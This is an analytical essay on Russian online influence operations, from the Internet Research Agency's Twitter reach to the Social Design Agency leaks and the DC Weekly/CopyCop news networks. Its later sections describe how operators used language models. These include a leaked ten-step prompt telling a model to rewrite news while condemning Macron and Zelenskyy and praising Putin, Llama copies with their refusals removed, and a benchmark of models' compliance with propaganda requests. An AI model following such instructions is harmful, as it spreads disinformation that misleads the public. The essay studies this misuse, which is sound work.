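Eady and colleagues studied 1,496 Americans who had shared their Twitter accounts with the polling firm YouGov. Respondents answered the same political questions in April and late October 2016, and after the election they reported how they had voted. The researchers collected 1.2 billion posts from the accounts that respondents followed and looked for accounts that Twitter had linked to foreign states. They counted any post from those accounts in a respondent's feed as an exposure, since they could not tell which posts people had read.

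Russian posts appeared in these feeds roughly 675,000 times. One per cent of respondents, about 15 people, accounted for 70% of those appearances, and 10% accounted for 98%. The 15 averaged about 130 Russian posts a day in their feeds. The 90% of respondents with the fewest averaged about ten each over the whole eight months.

One per cent of the Russian accounts supplied 89% of the Russian posts in people's feeds. Most people did not follow those accounts, and by election day 75–80% of exposures came from retweets by ordinary users.

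Strong Republicans received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents. Eady and colleagues looked for a second peak among strong Democrats, which one might expect if the Left Troll accounts had reached their intended audience, but found none. In the last month of the campaign, respondents had an average of four Russian posts a day in their feeds, though the median was zero, compared with an average of 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

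### Attitudes and votes

Eady and colleagues compared each person's answers before and after the campaign. People with more Russian posts in their feeds did not move towards Trump's positions on eight issues, and they did not come to see the candidates as further apart. For 17 of 18 such outcomes, the researchers could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary).

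They estimated that the posts changed support for Trump by −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to +0.78. Even an effect at the top of that range would have moved the margin by only about 0.33 points. That is less than Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin, the widest of his margins in the three states that formed Clinton's easiest route to victory (Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin). The effect is small because only about 21% of American adults used Twitter. If 0.78% of those users had switched from Clinton to Trump, they would have made up about 0.16% of all adults, and each switch moves the margin by two votes.

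In October 2017 and again in November, Bail, Guay and colleagues surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week for *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes* (2019). Twitter gave them a list of 4,256 agency accounts, so they could see who had interacted with one, such as by liking its posts or following it. They compared the 44 respondents who first did so between the two surveys with 1,106 who had not. They found no significant difference on any of six measures, which covered hostility to the other party, the respondent's own ideology, and the political accounts they followed.

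Bail and colleagues then looked at a longer period, from February 2016 to April 2018, for which their only measure was a five-point scale of ideology. The 213 people who had interacted with the agency at least once had not become more extreme, and neither had the 67 who had done so three times or more. People who mostly followed accounts on their own political side were the most likely to interact. Among respondents who had interacted, the agency's accounts received an average of 0.1% of their likes, mentions and retweets.

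### Objections to the null results

Both studies could have missed small effects. A simple comparison of 44 people with 1,106 reliably detects only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations. The earlier study's bound of 0.2 is tighter, but Eady and colleagues cite a field experiment on targeted political advertisements that found effects of about 0.01. Neither study can therefore show whether an agency post was as persuasive as an ordinary advertisement. This limitation matters less than it seems to, because an effect of that size on people who received ten posts in eight months would be tiny. The findings about who received the posts do not depend on detecting an effect.

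Exposure was also not random. People who follow accounts that retweet pro-Trump material may have been moving towards Trump anyway, which would make the posts look more persuasive than they were, yet the studies found no effect. Other problems push the estimates towards zero. Many posts in a feed go unread, and strong Republicans had little room to move further towards Trump, so their answers are a poor guide to how undecided voters would have reacted. However, the agency reached few undecided voters on Twitter.

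A more serious limit is that both studies covered only Twitter. On Facebook, the agency ran large groups that people chose to join. According to Lawfare's *What the Mueller Report Tells Us About Russian Influence Operations*, the most popular, "United Muslims of America", had over 300,000 followers by mid-2017. Another page, "Blacktivist", drew 11.2 million engagements. These audiences were substantial, though American Facebook users produced nearly nine billion interactions about the election during the campaign. The Twitter results cannot rule out a larger effect on Facebook or Instagram.

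Both studies would also have missed effects that spread through the news. If a journalist picked up one of the agency's stories, the coverage would reach people with and without Russian posts in their feeds, so comparing the two groups would not reveal its effect. Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked, which damaged trust in elections. That is plausible, but the damage would have come from people learning about the operation, and it isn't clear that ten times as many posts would have increased it.

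The main evidence for a larger effect comes from Almond, Du and Vogel's *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* (2022). They found that the agency tweeted 35% less in English on Russian public holidays, which gave them a natural experiment. On 15 such holidays between November 2014 and November 2016, PredictIt betting prices implied a chance of a Republican victory about one percentage point lower than on nearby days.

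Fifteen days is a small sample, and other events could have moved the odds. In 2016, one of the holidays fell on the day of Nevada's Republican caucuses and another on the day of the Orlando nightclub shooting. The agency also posted only about 200 fewer tweets on a typical holiday, and most feeds contained hardly any of its tweets, so it is hard to see how the drop could shift national odds within a day. Almond and colleagues point out that activity on other platforms may have fallen too. They found no effect on odds for the 2020 election or on the general mood of English-language tweets.

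### What a language model would have changed

With a language model, the agency could have written far more in 2016, but the extra posts would probably have reached much the same people. The 15 heaviest recipients would have had several hundred Russian posts a day in their feeds instead of 130, and most of the additional readers would have been committed Republicans. Nearly all of the agency's accounts already tweeted to almost nobody, so a shortage of text was not what kept it from reaching everyone else. Judging by this record, later operations will post more without reaching many more people, unless they also find or buy an audience.

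Of the skills the agency needed, language models best replace fluent writing in a foreign language. The agency paid extra for this skill and checked it constantly, and in 2020 people linked to the agency hired unwitting freelancers to write for a fake news outlet. In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2025), Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues tested 13 models, the newest from April 2024, on British election disinformation, some of it about particular areas of London. For almost all the models released since 2022, people failed to identify the text as machine-written more than half the time. Text from two of the models passed as human more often than text written by people.

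Later operations should therefore need fewer translators and work in more languages, including some that nobody on staff speaks. Better English may not have won the agency more readers, though. The groups in Florida agreed to join its rallies despite the clumsy emails, and in September 2017 one employee wrote to a relative about her posts: "the Americans believed that it was written by their people".

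## Russia's Social Design Agency: what leaked files show about targets and self-reporting

Twitter's list of accounts let researchers see who received the Internet Research Agency's posts. The evidence about the Social Design Agency, a Moscow public relations firm that has run covert campaigns for the Kremlin since at least 2022, includes thousands of its own leaked files. Some are reports in which the firm told officials how well it was doing.

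### The firm and its files

The agency's best-known campaign, Doppelganger, copied the websites of Western news outlets, such as the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, and put invented articles on the copies. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), the operators used paid advertisements, influencers, and fake profiles that posted links in comments to find readers. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) describes how the campaign used the advertising system of Meta, Facebook's owner. *Little Grey Men*, a Cardiff University report, describes very large numbers of throwaway accounts that attached themselves to prominent stories and trending hashtags.

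An FBI agent wrote the affidavit so that prosecutors could seize 32 of the campaign's domains. Its exhibits include the agency's project proposals and its notes from meetings with Russia's Presidential Administration. The agent identified Sergei Kiriyenko, the administration's first deputy chief of staff, as the main official directing the work.

In September 2024, a group of European newsrooms reported on thousands of files from the agency's servers. Laine and Morozova (2024), in *Leaked Files from Putin's Troll Factory*, found that these files were consistent with the FBI's records. CORRECTIV's *Inside Doppelganger* (2024) recounts that another batch had already reached the *Washington Post* through a Western intelligence service.

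Another 73 files, the latest from April 2026, leaked this year. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) uses historical internet records to confirm that 42 websites in the leaked screenshots had existed. Chats in the files show officials closely supervising the agency. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) describes Sofia Zakharova, an official in the administration, handling funding and waiting for approval from "SVK", apparently Kiriyenko. After the 2024 leak, she demanded to know why the agency's head, Ilya Gambashidze, had taken notes at closed meetings at all.

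### Quotas and targets

The agency set quotas for each project. One project for Germany and France required 60 cartoons, 180 memes and 400 comments on articles. Another, aimed at Ukrainians, required 300 comments a day, and a third planned 50,000 comments a month across 20 regions of Ukraine. Staff logged each comment's date, platform, username and link in a spreadsheet, according to Militarnyi's *Journalists Reveal Kremlin's Disinformation Contractor*.

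The agency also reported a total of 33.9 million comments for the first four months of 2024, or about 280,000 a day, roughly 170 times the rate in the Ukrainian regional plan. Its records list eight "commentators" and a "bot farm operator". To post all the comments by hand, each of the eight would have needed to write more than one a second, eight hours a day, seven days a week. Either software posted nearly all of them or the agency inflated the count.

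Some of its targets did concern public opinion. The agency would count its German project a success if the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) polled at 20%, and if 55% of Germans were unwilling to sacrifice their well-being for victory in the war in Ukraine. It also wanted France's far-right National Rally at 20%. The AfD won 20.8% of the vote in February 2025, so the agency could have claimed to have met that target regardless of its own contribution.

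After the European Parliament elections of June 2024, the agency declared its social media campaign a "serious success" because right-wing parties had gained seats. Later in the same document, it warned that these gains might not help Russia, since Italy's Giorgia Meloni supported Ukraine and France's Marine Le Pen had applauded Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy.

A newer planning file is almost entirely about output. These monthly targets come from a translation of it that Khodorkovsky's blog published in *Projects 2026*.

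| Project | Monthly targets |
|---|---|
| Four websites posing as think tanks | 230 texts, 500 images, 300 social media posts |
| "Opinion-leader circles" | 2,000 messages posted on social media |
| "AI News", for France | 90 video clips, each adapted for six platforms |
| "Russian Wave", translations for France and Germany | 400 long articles, 400 news items |
| Imitation Wikipedia for Germany | 100 edited articles, 100 graphics |

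The file sets no targets for number of readers. Baker and Bengani consider the agency more like a Western consultancy than the quota-driven Internet Research Agency, but the file suggests that the Social Design Agency still used quotas. A separate proposal, for an imitation Wikipedia in Armenia, did set an audience target of 5,000 daily visitors within three months.

### Press coverage as proof

The agency also collected evidence that people had noticed its work. *Putin’s “Doppelgängers”* (Lyndell, 2026) describes a folder that staff compiled for the Presidential Administration, titled "Collection of publications on the work of the Doppelgänger group". It held posts by people who had repeated a false story that Zelenskyy's associates had bought yachts, articles debunking the story, and reports on Stars of David that Russian agents had painted on buildings in Paris.

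Later reports follow the same pattern. In September 2025, men left severed pigs' heads outside nine mosques and cultural centres in and around Paris. The internal account of the operation ends with a long list of news articles about it in French, English and Russian. When vandals in Germany blocked hundreds of car exhausts and left stickers that seemed to blame the Green Party, someone in the chats sent Zakharova a link with the message "Deutsche Welle is writing about us".

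Laine and colleagues caution that many of the leaked files have no clear author, so an operation described in them could have started with the agency, with the administration or elsewhere. A contractor that needs to impress officials has a reason to include other people's work in its files.

### What outsiders could measure

In June 2025 a video posing as a report by the Saudi-based network Al Arabiya claimed that Zelenskyy had bought his mother a $3.2 million flat in Dubai's Burj Khalifa. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* describes an internal agency report, created within days, which estimated that the story could have reached 86 million views and attributed over 10 million of them to 19 unnamed "project contractors".

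RFE/RL found two posts on X that repeated the claim, with about 2 million and 1.5 million views. Together they account for about 4% of the agency's figure of 86 million. Other posts must have added views, but nobody outside the agency has verified its total. A few million views is still a substantial audience, and far more than the agency's throwaway accounts usually got. The hoax spread through accounts that already had followers, as the most successful Rybar tweets did.

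DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) rates the agency's reach more highly. The company, which sells data on internet domains, estimates that a typical Doppelganger story reaches 1.5 to 2.7 million users. It based this range mainly on the subscriber counts of Telegram channels that pass the stories on, adjusted for people who subscribe to several. But subscribers do not read every post, and several of the largest channels are pro-Kremlin Russian outlets, whose followers are unlikely to be the German or French voters the agency was trying to influence.

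Other evidence suggests that the agency's routine material reached small audiences. In May 2024 OpenAI published a report on five operations that had used its models, including Doppelganger, and rated none above Category Two on the Breakout Scale. The most successful material reached much larger audiences. For example, Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican member of Congress, spread a story about Ukrainian children that Zakharova said her side had fabricated. If Zakharova's claim is true, the story would rank as Category Five.

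Armenia's election in June 2026 is a further, crude test. An internal report claimed over ten million views for a false story that the prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, had bought a villa in Marseille, but he won decisively. The figure was worldwide, and Armenia has only about three million people, so most of those views probably came from people who could not vote there.

### Misleading the Kremlin

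In his *Foreign Affairs* essay *The Lies Russia Tells Itself*, Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, drew on the 2024 files to argue that the agency misled its own funders more successfully than it misled the West. He also argued that anxious Western coverage gave Doppelganger its biggest boost. Investigators who exposed the campaign supplied evidence that it mattered, which its contractors could not produce themselves.

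Much of the record supports him. The agency reported more comments than its staff could have written, took credit for election results it could not show it had caused, and sent debunkings of its work to the Kremlin as evidence of its success. Han's account of the Chinese commentators describes the same pattern, but more money is at stake here because a private firm has to win its next contract. *The Kremlin's New Contractors* (Shekhovtsov, 2025) describes a Russian market for political warfare in which private firms now work.

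Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025), in *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, reach a more worrying conclusion than Rid from over 3,000 leaked documents of the same kind. Like Rid, they think some Western analyses overestimated the campaign's impact and that the agency exploited countermeasures to strengthen its position. onepercentrule, in *Weapons of Mass Confusion*, quotes their description of the agency's standard: "Being factchecked, debunked, denounced, is success." But they treat the cloned websites as one tactic in a long-term, state-sponsored information war. On this view, the clones' small readership is weak evidence about the rest of the agency's work.

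The two accounts differ most over whether the Kremlin was fooled. Rid's argument is strongest if officials wanted to change Western opinion and believed they were doing so. Some evidence suggests that they knew what they were buying. Zakharova, the client's representative, boasted of the story about Ukrainian children: "The Americans seriously published it. That's a success!" According to one leaked message, the more influence campaigns Russia takes part in, the stronger its image as a global power becomes. If officials want that image, a Western newspaper that exposes a Russian plot gives them part of what they paid for, and the folder of clippings is an honest report of the results.

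The physical operations support the more serious assessment. A Serbian court convicted three men over the pigs' heads and found that Russian intelligence had directed them. Such an attack frightens people directly, and reporters cover it because it really happened, so it needs neither bots nor an audience of its own. Pamment told Laine and colleagues that the new files indicate "a pattern of reckless escalation". An analyst at Hybrid CoE, a Helsinki centre that advises governments, added that the effects might take years to appear, which may be true but is nearly impossible to test now.

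Rid makes the stronger argument about the agency's online reach. But low view counts for fake articles are not a good reason to dismiss its capacity for harm.

### How the agency used AI

The affidavit mentions advertisements the campaign made with AI tools. OpenAI reported in May 2024 that people linked to Doppelganger had used its models to write comments in five languages for X and the joke site 9GAG, to translate and edit articles, and to turn news stories into Facebook posts. Several firms worked on Doppelganger, so these users may not all have worked for the agency.

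The leaked files contain instructions that look like prompts. One begins, "Write a 400-character comment from a 38-year-old American woman". Others ask for the views of German and Polish women of the same age, and *Write like a 38-year-old Israeli woman* (Lyndell and Aronov, 2026) reports one for Israel. A person could follow such instructions, and Laine and Morozova present them as guidance for commenters. However, the character limit and the fixed template, which keeps the woman's age at 38 in these examples, suggest they were written for a language model.

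By 2026 the agency's plans gave AI a larger role. According to Lyndell, its strategists use AI to identify each country's most sensitive issues, and its designers make deepfakes. The "AI News" project has a target of 540 videos a month for French audiences. Laine and colleagues describe the German imitation of Wikipedia as AI-driven, and its database already held over 200,000 pages. Staff planned to edit 100 articles a month, or about 0.6% of the pages in a year, and to feed the edited articles to chatbots.

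None of this shows that the agency has cut many staff. Britain named 49 people who worked for the firm, including writers, translators and video makers, when it announced new sanctions in May 2026. Lyndell estimates that the wider team under the Presidential Administration numbers in the hundreds and judges that it has had more failures than successes.

### What the files predict

A firm whose pay depends on reported volume is likely to use language models first to raise that volume. The agency has already used them to produce more comments, and its quotas don't reward writing fewer, better ones. It is also likely to use models to write the reports themselves, as Chinese police-linked operators later did with ChatGPT.

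Officials may eventually stop being impressed by the volume of comments a contractor produces, once they know that a language model can write a million overnight. The contractor would then need other evidence of its value, most obviously views, press coverage and statements by politicians. The 2025 reports show some movement in this direction, although the targets for 2026 still mostly count output. A shift towards stunts and well-known accounts would fit this prediction, but a move to measure what audiences believe would count against it.

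Influence contractors are likely to keep counting public exposure as success, so they could cite AI companies' disruption reports as evidence of their impact. A report that gives an operation a low Breakout rating should be less useful to them than one that only warns of the threat, though the Social Design Agency also counted debunkings as successes.

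## DC Weekly and CopyCop: Russian news sites before and after a language model

The leaked files show how the Social Design Agency planned to use AI, but not what its output looked like before and after. Researchers have that record for another Russian operation's website, DC Weekly, which posed as a Washington news outlet. In September 2023 its operators stopped copying other outlets' articles and began using a language model to rewrite them. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, measured what changed. Two of the team, Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, had earlier classified the Internet Research Agency's Twitter accounts.

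### From copying to rewriting

In December 2023 the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub exposed DC Weekly as part of a Russian operation that spread invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. The operators had used a ready-made publishing template and made up all the journalists. Wack and colleagues had already downloaded almost everything on the site, and they analysed the 22,889 articles it published from April to November 2023, about 94 a day.

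Until September, every article came from a few outlets, mainly The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and RT, the Russian state broadcaster. The operators pasted the text almost unchanged and sometimes replaced the original outlet's name with their own. From 20 September, searches for the wording found no match, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles that other outlets had published the same day, now mostly Fox News and Russian state media. One article on 20 September carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it and that its views were not necessarily those of Fox News. This was the first prompt leak, and it appeared on the day the wording changed, so the date of the switch is well established.

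Later leaks revealed some of the instructions. One article carried a note that it took a cynical tone towards the US government and NATO, and another carried a note that it favoured Republicans and Donald Trump. The operators also had a model score possible source articles. It gave 75 to a Fox News report on alleged abuses by the US tax authority, partly because the story could affect public trust in government. The researchers presume that the operators published the articles with the highest scores.

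DC Weekly had apparently never employed writers for a language model to replace, and it already got its text almost free by copying. The model reworded articles so that a search engine could not trace them, translated from Russian, helped choose stories, and could give any outlet's article the desired slant.

### More articles

After the switch, DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the busier part of the earlier period. Wack and colleagues chose the busier part because output had dropped sharply in the two months before the switch, and comparing with those months would have exaggerated the gain.

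A regression discontinuity analysis, which looks for a jump at a cutoff date and assumes that nothing else changed at that moment, also found a significant increase in weekly articles. This is weaker evidence than the 2.4-fold rise because the weeks just before the cutoff were unusual. If the operators had slowed down to build the new system, part of the jump was only a return to normal.

The language model may not account for all of the 2.4-fold increase. The operators could have hired staff, changed managers or received more money in the same months, and the researchers say they cannot rule out such internal changes. Hamas's attack on Israel, 17 days after the switch, also gave every news site more to publish. No similar site that kept copying articles is available for comparison.

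Even if the new system caused the whole increase, the model's writing may not have been the reason, since a simple program could have copied 2.4 times as many articles. More likely, the operators had been short of suitable articles to copy, because the hyperpartisan outlets they relied on published a limited number of stories on a limited range of topics. Once a model could add the slant, they could use almost any outlet's news.

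### A wider range of topics

To measure variety, Wack and colleagues used a topic model, a statistical method that treats each article as a mixture of topics and estimates the share of each. They then calculated each article's entropy, which in its standard form is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. An article about a single topic has an entropy of 0, and one split evenly between two topics has about 0.69 (using natural logarithms). With 28 topics, average entropy rose from 0.29 before the switch to 0.45 after it. It also rose with every other number of topics they tried, from 4 to 48.

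The measure is an average over individual articles, so the increase shows that a typical article combined more topics after the switch. The researchers take it as a sign that the site covered more subjects, but a site that published one article on each of 28 separate topics would score 0, and one that published the same mixed article every day could score highly. The change in sources is better evidence that the site became broader.

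Another test compared articles from June and October 2023, using a classifier that scored from 0 to 1 how well a description fitted each article. The average score for mentioning guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69, for mentioning crime from 0.61 to 0.83, and for being international news from 0.70 to 0.83. The score for US domestic news fell from 0.57 to 0.39. The scores for guns and crime still rose after the researchers controlled for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel. But the researchers could not tell whether the operators wanted more crime stories or simply got them with the new system. Fox News's choice of stories alone might explain the change.

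### The survey experiment

Wack and colleagues also tested whether the rewritten articles were less convincing. They randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period, reproduced them as they had looked on the site, and agreed on the main claim of each. They recruited 892 American adults online, balanced by age, gender and political affiliation, and analysed the answers of 880. Each respondent read material from only one period, then rated the website's credibility and their own agreement with the author's claim on five-point scales.

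Articles from both periods substantially raised agreement above the baseline. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive than the rewritten ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The site's credibility rating differed by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1 (P = 0.513), which gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.02 to +0.05. Rewriting therefore probably did not change the site's credibility much.

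This is a good result for a language model from 2023, since the copied articles came from people who write partisan news for a living. Newer models may well do better. However, it is not evidence that DC Weekly changed the minds of its actual readers. The survey showed every respondent an article and asked about its claim immediately, as laboratory persuasion experiments usually do, whereas visitors to the real site had to find the article first. The survey estimates the effect per view but does not measure the number of views.

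The survey probably did not test DC Weekly's invented stories either, though they mattered most. The site ran more than a dozen of them among thousands of articles, so a random sample of ten articles from each period would most likely include none.

### What the filler was for

Wack and colleagues think most DC Weekly articles served as background for its invented stories. Someone who followed a link to one of those stories would find a site with the day's news, named journalists and a consistent political outlook, and might take it for a real outlet. This technique is part of narrative laundering, in which operators pass a false story through several outlets to hide its origin.

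The best-known example was the false claim that Volodymyr Zelenskyy had bought several luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, as did members of the US Congress, which would make it a Category Five on the Breakout Scale. The Social Design Agency's folder of press clippings also included posts about a yacht story, although DC Weekly belonged to a different operation. The two operations could have cooperated, or the agency could have taken credit for someone else's success.

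It is unclear how much the filler contributed. Many people who shared the yacht story may never have opened DC Weekly, and those who did may not have looked at anything else on the site. An experiment could compare how many people believe the same invented story on an empty website and on one full of news, but the survey did not do this. The site also did not need a language model to produce filler, since it had used copied articles for years.

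The invented stories use deepfakes and staged videos, some with amateur actors, according to SGDSN, the French government's defence and security secretariat. It judges that the operation's main aim is to discredit Ukraine's government, probably in the hope of ending Western aid.

### The successor sites

The BBC report led the operators to abandon one name, but they quickly created similar sites. These sites posed as local newspapers and revived the names of defunct ones, such as the Miami Chronicle. Researchers call the wider operation Storm-1516 and its network of news sites CopyCop, though some use the names interchangeably.

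John Mark Dougan, a former deputy sheriff from Florida who fled to Moscow, is the network's best-known figure. Recorded Future (2024), a company that sells intelligence on online threats, noted that Dougan had claimed to own the new sites but denied that they belonged to a Russian operation. In November 2026 hackers published data from his devices. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation "Storm-1516"* (Hock, 2026) reports that a Moscow think tank, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, financed his work. In 2022 and 2023 a man identified in earlier media reports as an officer in GRU Unit 29155 regularly sent Dougan proof of payment for the running of the fake sites.

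The network grew quickly:

- NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, traced 167 Russian disinformation sites in an investigation that began with a single Washington-themed one, as it recounts in *The Fugitive Florida Deputy Sheriff Who Became a Kremlin Disinformation Impresario*.
- By May 2024 the network was publishing over 19,000 articles a month, according to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*. DC Weekly had averaged about 2,900 a month.
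- Between 10 and 12 May 2024 the operators registered 120 more sites aimed at the US election, and the network had over 1,000 invented author profiles, Recorded Future found that June.
- In 2025 they added at least 300 sites, including 94 aimed at Germany and 141 at France, and began publishing in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, according to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025).

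Readership did not grow in the same way. As of June 2024, the new AI-written articles had received little or no amplification on social media. In 2025 Recorded Future examined 35 new sites aimed at Americans. The operators had used only six of them for invented stories or had them mentioned on social media. The other 29 republished rewritten news, apparently with no readers. The company thinks the operators keep adding articles to such sites until they need to use one of the sites.

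The invented stories did far better. Recorded Future reports that they regularly drew high engagement from real users because a group of pro-Russian influencers promoted them. Hock also credits influencers with significant reach in some cases. In May 2025 a CopyCop site aimed at France carried the false story about the Armenian prime minister's villa that later appeared in a Social Design Agency report.

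How much labour the model saved depends on what the operators would have done without it. If a person needs half an hour to rewrite an article, the network's 19,000 articles a month would take 9,500 hours, or about 60 full-time staff, compared with 80 people in the Internet Research Agency's American department. But DC Weekly's operators had not paid people to rewrite articles before, so the model did not replace that work. If copying an article takes three minutes, the same output needs about six people, and a program could replace most of them. *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026) concludes from the hacked messages that Dougan received almost no money for his work, and that by 2026 he was broke and largely forgotten.

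The operation has continued. In September 2026, DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) described a campaign to make foreigners doubt that the Baltic states could defend themselves. YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026) reported false claims about three candidates just before the US midterm elections.

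Storm-1516 may now depend less on invented newspapers. Shandra (2026), in *A Russian disinformation campaign cloned Euromaidan Press to blame Ukraine*, describes how someone copied her outlet's site to blame Ukraine for a Russian strike, and researchers tied the copy to Storm-1516. Russian fakes that used the names of trusted media rose by 850% in a year, according to NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands*. A copied brand already has a reputation, so it has less need for thousands of filler articles. If filler had made unknown sites very credible, the operators would have had less reason to borrow real names.

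Filler articles might also help get propaganda into AI answers. Wannenmacher (2026), in *Dougan-Leak*, reports that the hacked files include plans to do this, and a chatbot can draw on articles that no person has ever opened.

### Instructions left in French articles

DC Weekly's leaks came from a small number of articles. In *Propaganda Forensics* (2026), Icard, Vuichard and colleagues searched for leaks in 2,646 French articles published on 84 of the network's sites between December 2024 and December 2025. They compared these articles with 2,385 articles of ordinary French journalism from 12 sources. The collection is incomplete because sites were disappearing while they gathered it, and all 84 have since shut down.

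They used a language model to look for prompt leaks and found at least one on 50 of the 84 sites. There were three kinds:

- 115 articles contained comments on the task, such as a note that the original article did not mention President Emmanuel Macron.
- In 81 articles the model adopted an identity from its instructions, typically an expert with more than 30 years' experience. Most of these were on one site.
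- 42 articles contained stray English, including phrases that were half English and half French.

Together these make up 9% of the collection. The researchers did not check the search against human judgments, so the figure is approximate.

The most revealing leak was a checklist at the end of an article about Jeffrey Epstein, in which the model reported on how it had followed ten instructions. The operators had told it to:

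1. extract the main text of the source article;
2. rewrite it in French;
3. change the wording while keeping the substance and the people;
4. remove any mention of other media;
5. condemn Macron and his government;
6. condemn Zelenskyy;
7. condemn Ukraine's military leadership;
8. dwell on France's economic problems, if the source mentioned them;
9. write positively about Vladimir Putin;
10. leave out people whom the source did not mention.

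The last instruction conflicts with several of the others whenever the source is about something else. The model's output for one article included a note that the original did not discuss the French economy, but that the rewrite subtly added some economic criticism anyway. Another article, about thefts of expensive bicycles, blamed Macron's government for ignoring the problem. Apart from the praise for Putin, these instructions are much like those that DC Weekly's operators gave GPT-3 in 2023, which also had the model add a fixed political slant to ordinary news.

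Icard and colleagues believe that the operators applied one fixed specification across the whole collection. The full checklist comes from a single article, but scattered notes about Macron suggest that at least some other prompts contained similar lines. The researchers also tested whether the articles showed the expected effects of these instructions. Quotations appeared in 11% of sentences on average, against 32% in ordinary journalism, as one would expect if the model removed references to other media. The articles were also more negative than ordinary journalism and grew more negative towards the end. About 10% shared more than half of their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% of the ordinary ones.

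These differences fit the checklist, but many partisan websites also quote less and complain more than a mainstream newspaper. A better comparison would be with human-written French partisan sites.

Prompt leaks are strong evidence of what the operators asked for, and anyone can check them. They don't identify the operators, and they are more likely to reveal the work of careless ones. An article without a leak may still come from a model.

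### Which models wrote the articles

Recorded Future concluded in 2025 that CopyCop ran its own copies of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model, which other people had altered to remove its refusals. Its evidence included a model-generated message in an article on the site Bayou City News that gave a knowledge cutoff of January 2023, close to the March 2023 cutoff of a small Llama 3 model. In January 2025 Dougan also told a Moscow audience that he had asked TASS, a Russian state news agency, for articles with which to retrain Western models, and mentioned an uncensored Llama. A script he showed on French television called a program for running models on one's own machine. Recorded Future also cites findings by the *Washington Post* and the US Treasury that the GRU paid for Dougan's servers.

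Icard and colleagues tested this attribution independently. Their method relies on the finding that a language model, when asked to rewrite a text, makes fewer changes if a model wrote the original. They had seven models rewrite both sets of articles and measured similarity as

1 − (number of single-character edits) / (length of the longer text)

If a Llama model had written the propaganda, Llama models should have changed it less than they changed the real journalism. All three Llama models did, but so did Mistral, a French open-weight model, and Zephyr, which is based on Mistral. Neither had been considered a likely source of the propaganda, yet the gap was largest for Mistral. Google's Gemma changed the propaganda more than the journalism, and Alibaba's Qwen showed no significant difference.

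The test is therefore evidence that the operators used a Llama model, but it does not identify which one, and they might have used Mistral too. The test is also weaker because the two collections differ in style as well as authorship, and a model might change simple, repetitive prose less regardless of who wrote it. Dougan's own statements and equipment are better evidence for Llama than the test.

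### Can refusals stop an operator that runs its own model?

In 2023 DC Weekly depended on OpenAI, which could have closed its operators' accounts. The network's later switch to running its own model removed that risk, but there is no public evidence that a ban caused the switch. Dougan complained about Western bias in the available models, which suggests that their behaviour was part of the reason, but he may also have wanted secrecy or lower costs.

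*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) measured how readily 17 models help with state propaganda. Each week the system collects about a million items from outlets and accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran, and extracts claims that would do harm if many people believed them. It excludes claims that a fact-check found to be true and samples 50 of the rest. Researchers then ask each model in four ways to write social media content promoting each claim, from a plain request for a post to an elaborate prompt that gives the model a role such as a news influencer. Another model judges the answers, and counts an answer as compliant if it repeats the claim at full strength or makes it worse. The judge agreed with human raters 92.3% of the time.

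They also tested the models on harmless political facts and on accurate statements that criticise China. The table shows the share of requests that nine of the models complied with in July 2026.

| Model | Can anyone download it? | State propaganda claims | Harmless political facts | Accurate criticism of China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 9% | 70% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5 | No | 13% | 70% | 83% |
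| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 44% | 95% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | 63% | 98% | 90% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | 66% | 91% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Yes | 67% | 96% | 18% |
| GLM 5.2 | Yes | 76% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Yes | 78% | 97% | 97% |
| Ministral 14B | Yes | 91% | 96% | 98% |

The seven most compliant of the 17 models were all open-weight. The three Ministral models, from the French company Mistral, made the claim worse than requested in 62–67% of their answers. In one case, a Ministral model added an accusation about turning pathogens into weapons. GPT-5.6 Sol never made the claim worse, and it weakened the claim in about a third of its answers. DeepSeek's low score on China comes from political censorship, not caution about propaganda, since the same model complied with two-thirds of the propaganda requests.

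The benchmark measures how often models comply, not whether the posts would persuade or reach anyone. All the prompts were in English, and Quelle and colleagues expect models to comply more in other languages. The requests also differ from CopyCop's main task, since most of the network's articles are real news with a slant. A French columnist could also ask a model to condemn Macron in an article about bicycle thefts. Models that refuse to write many false claims might still write slanted articles like this, so even strict companies probably could not stop such filler through refusals alone without also turning away ordinary political writers.

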